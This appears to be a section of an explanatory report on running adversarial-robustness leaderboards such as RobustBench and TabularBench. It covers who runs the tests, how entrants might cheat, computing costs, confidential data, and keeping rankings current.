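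The leaderboards show little sign of this among ordinary adversarially trained networks. Eleven of the developers' own tests on CIFAR-10 added the MultiTargeted attack, which lowered scores by at most 0.13 points. It isn't a very independent check, because it pushes images towards each wrong class in turn, much as part of AutoAttack does. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench also records results from MALT, another group's attack, which lowered two scores by 0.01 and 0.06 points. The large drops occurred in models with unusual components, such as MeanSparse. Their developers may not have intended to exploit AutoAttack, since choosing a component because it raises the AutoAttack score can have the same effect.

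### Who runs the test

| Who runs it | How an entrant could gain unfairly | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers, on a submitted model | Train on the public test data, or choose the version that scores best on it | Maintainers, in computing time |
| Entrants, with supplied code | The same, or change the code or the reported score | Entrants |
| A server with hidden data | Submit many times and learn from the scores, or submit a program that copies the data | Organisers, for computing, security and new data |

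The Android contest used the arrangement that needs the fewest resources from organisers. Under the instructions in ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, entrants download the data, evaluate their detector with the supplied code and send in the results. Organisers can limit cheating in such a contest by rerunning the leading entries and a random sample of the rest.

Honest entrants can also get different results on different machines. Croce and colleagues found that the same ImageNet model's clean accuracy varied by up to 0.16 points between software versions, more than the gap in robust accuracy between the top two ImageNet models. The maintainers therefore fixed the software versions, although they didn't expect the overall ranking to change.

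A server makes it practical to hide the data, as the 2017 contest did. To stop entrants from learning the answers through repeated submissions, organisers can limit the number of scored attempts and use a second hidden set for the final ranking. Hiding the attack is riskier, because outsiders can't check it for errors like those Carlini found in DEEPSEC. Organisers can avoid that problem by publishing the attack and hiding only the data.

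### How much computing a leaderboard needs

Croce and colleagues timed AutoAttack on a single Tesla V100, a graphics processor from 2017.

| Dataset and type of change | Network | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-28-10 | 62.82% | 11.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.80% | 15.1 hours |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-34-10 | 28.84% | 6.6 hours |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ (5,000 images) | ResNet-18 | 25.31% | 1.6 hours |

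Robust models take longer to test because AutoAttack moves on from an image once an attack succeeds. Larger models also take longer. The current CIFAR-10 leader, a WideResNet-94-16, needs roughly ten times as much computation per image as the network in the first row, so its test would take about five days on the same processor. If all 98 robust CIFAR-10 models took 11.8 hours each, retesting them after a change to the attack would take 48 days on one processor.

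Tabular tests run much faster. Excluding the malware data, CAA took at most 182 seconds per network in the 2024 experiments. At that rate, testing all 270 TabularBench models would take under 14 hours, about as long as one AutoAttack run on a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network. Testing them all with ten times as many generations would take less than six days.

Checking that altered apps still work could take longer than the attack. Scano and colleagues ran each app for four minutes on a physical phone. At that rate, one phone would need about three and a half days per detector to run the altered versions of the 1,250 malicious apps in ELSA's test, plus another three and a half days to run the originals once. Maintainers could save time by running only the altered apps that evade detection.

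### Confidential records and private detectors

Image researchers can usually share their test data, but banks and hospitals often can't. Even among TabularBench's five public datasets, the intensive-care records are under a restricted health-data licence, and the botnet data's licence forbids commercial use. Publishing the domain constraints as code could also reveal fields that a lender calculates in secret.

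Confidential data can also leak through a model. Croce and colleagues tested whether an outsider could tell from a model's confidence that a particular image had been in its training set. Some robust models leaked more than a normally trained one and others less, depending mainly on how much better they did on training images than on new ones. Publishing a model trained on patient data could therefore reveal whose records were used. The risk is more direct for tabular foundation models, because anyone who runs one also needs the past records that go in its context.

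A company that sells a malware detector worries instead that criminals could use a published copy to test their programs. Keeping the model private doesn't fully protect it. Croce and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on one robust image model often fool others, so an attacker could practise on a similar public model. But a published copy would make the attack easier.

As a compromise, RobustBench lets developers give a checkpoint only to the maintainers. The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard has 99 entries, while Croce and colleagues list 76 models in the public Model Zoo. They say they haven't yet added some models and that some developers don't want theirs included. Private checkpoints make it harder for outsiders to find the failures that AutoAttack misses.

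Developers who won't share a checkpoint at all could offer query access, where the maintainers send inputs and receive scores. This rules out white-box attacks, but that may matter less on tabular data than on images, because CAA's genetic search needs only scores and often beats its gradient attack. The search would need about 10 million queries to attack 1,000 rows, which would cost $10,000 at a tenth of a cent per query. Developers could also change the model between tests, or recognise the test traffic and treat it differently.

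When the records themselves are confidential, the maintainers could send the test to the data holder instead. A hospital, for example, would run the attack on its own computers and return only the scores. It would also need to run every competing model on the same records, and the maintainers couldn't inspect the altered records or repeat the test without its help. They could include a public dataset and a reference model with a known score to check that the hospital had installed the test correctly, but this wouldn't detect a hospital that misreported its results.

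Full submission under a confidentiality agreement is the best of the three options for ranking models, because the maintainers can use every kind of attack and run new attacks on old entries. Scores from query access should go in a separate column, because attacks limited to queries are weaker. Sending out the test is better suited to a hospital choosing between models than to a public ranking.

### Keeping the leaderboard current

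RobustBench costs little to host. In 2021 the website and code storage were free, and the models took up 24 GB on a storage plan that cost $2 a month. The maintainers ran the tests on their universities' processors at no extra cost. These figures don't include the maintainers' time, which is harder to secure over the long term.

Croce and colleagues have corrected errors as well as added models. In May 2022 they fixed how they resized ImageNet pictures for the corruption tests, and the top two models swapped places. The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard grew from 63 entries in 2021 to 99, and the CIFAR-100 one from 14 to 38, mostly with models from other research groups. But new entries seem to have stopped, and as of the end of August 2025, Croce and colleagues had not changed the project's code since March.

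The two closest copies of RobustBench have attracted less outside work. The models in TabularBench's 2024 study and the attacks in its documentation all come from Simonetto's group. The Graph Robustness Benchmark opened to submissions in 2021, but Ngo and colleagues built a separate benchmark to compare graph defences in 2026. An open submission form evidently isn't enough to make a leaderboard a field's standard place to report results.

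*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a useful example of upkeep, although it ranks tabular models on ordinary predictions and runs no attacks. Its developers object that most benchmarks stay fixed even after someone finds a flaw or releases a better model. They recruited a team of maintainers from the start and published procedures for updating the benchmark. A robustness leaderboard would also need a procedure for replacing its attack.

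Malware leaderboards have to replace their data too. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues explain in *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition* that drift forces developers to keep retraining their detectors on newly labelled samples. A leaderboard with a fixed test set would gradually come to measure how well detectors catch old malware. Random splits hide this problem in other data, such as TabularBench's loans, where the test and training sets come from the same years.

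New data also partly solves the secrecy problem. If developers submit a detector in January and the maintainers test it on apps that first appear in later months, nobody can have tuned it to those apps. To keep the scores comparable, the maintainers would have to rerun the older detectors on the same apps, which is possible only if they have kept the checkpoints. They should also show when they last tested each entry and with which version of the attack, so readers can recognise outdated scores if the updates stop.
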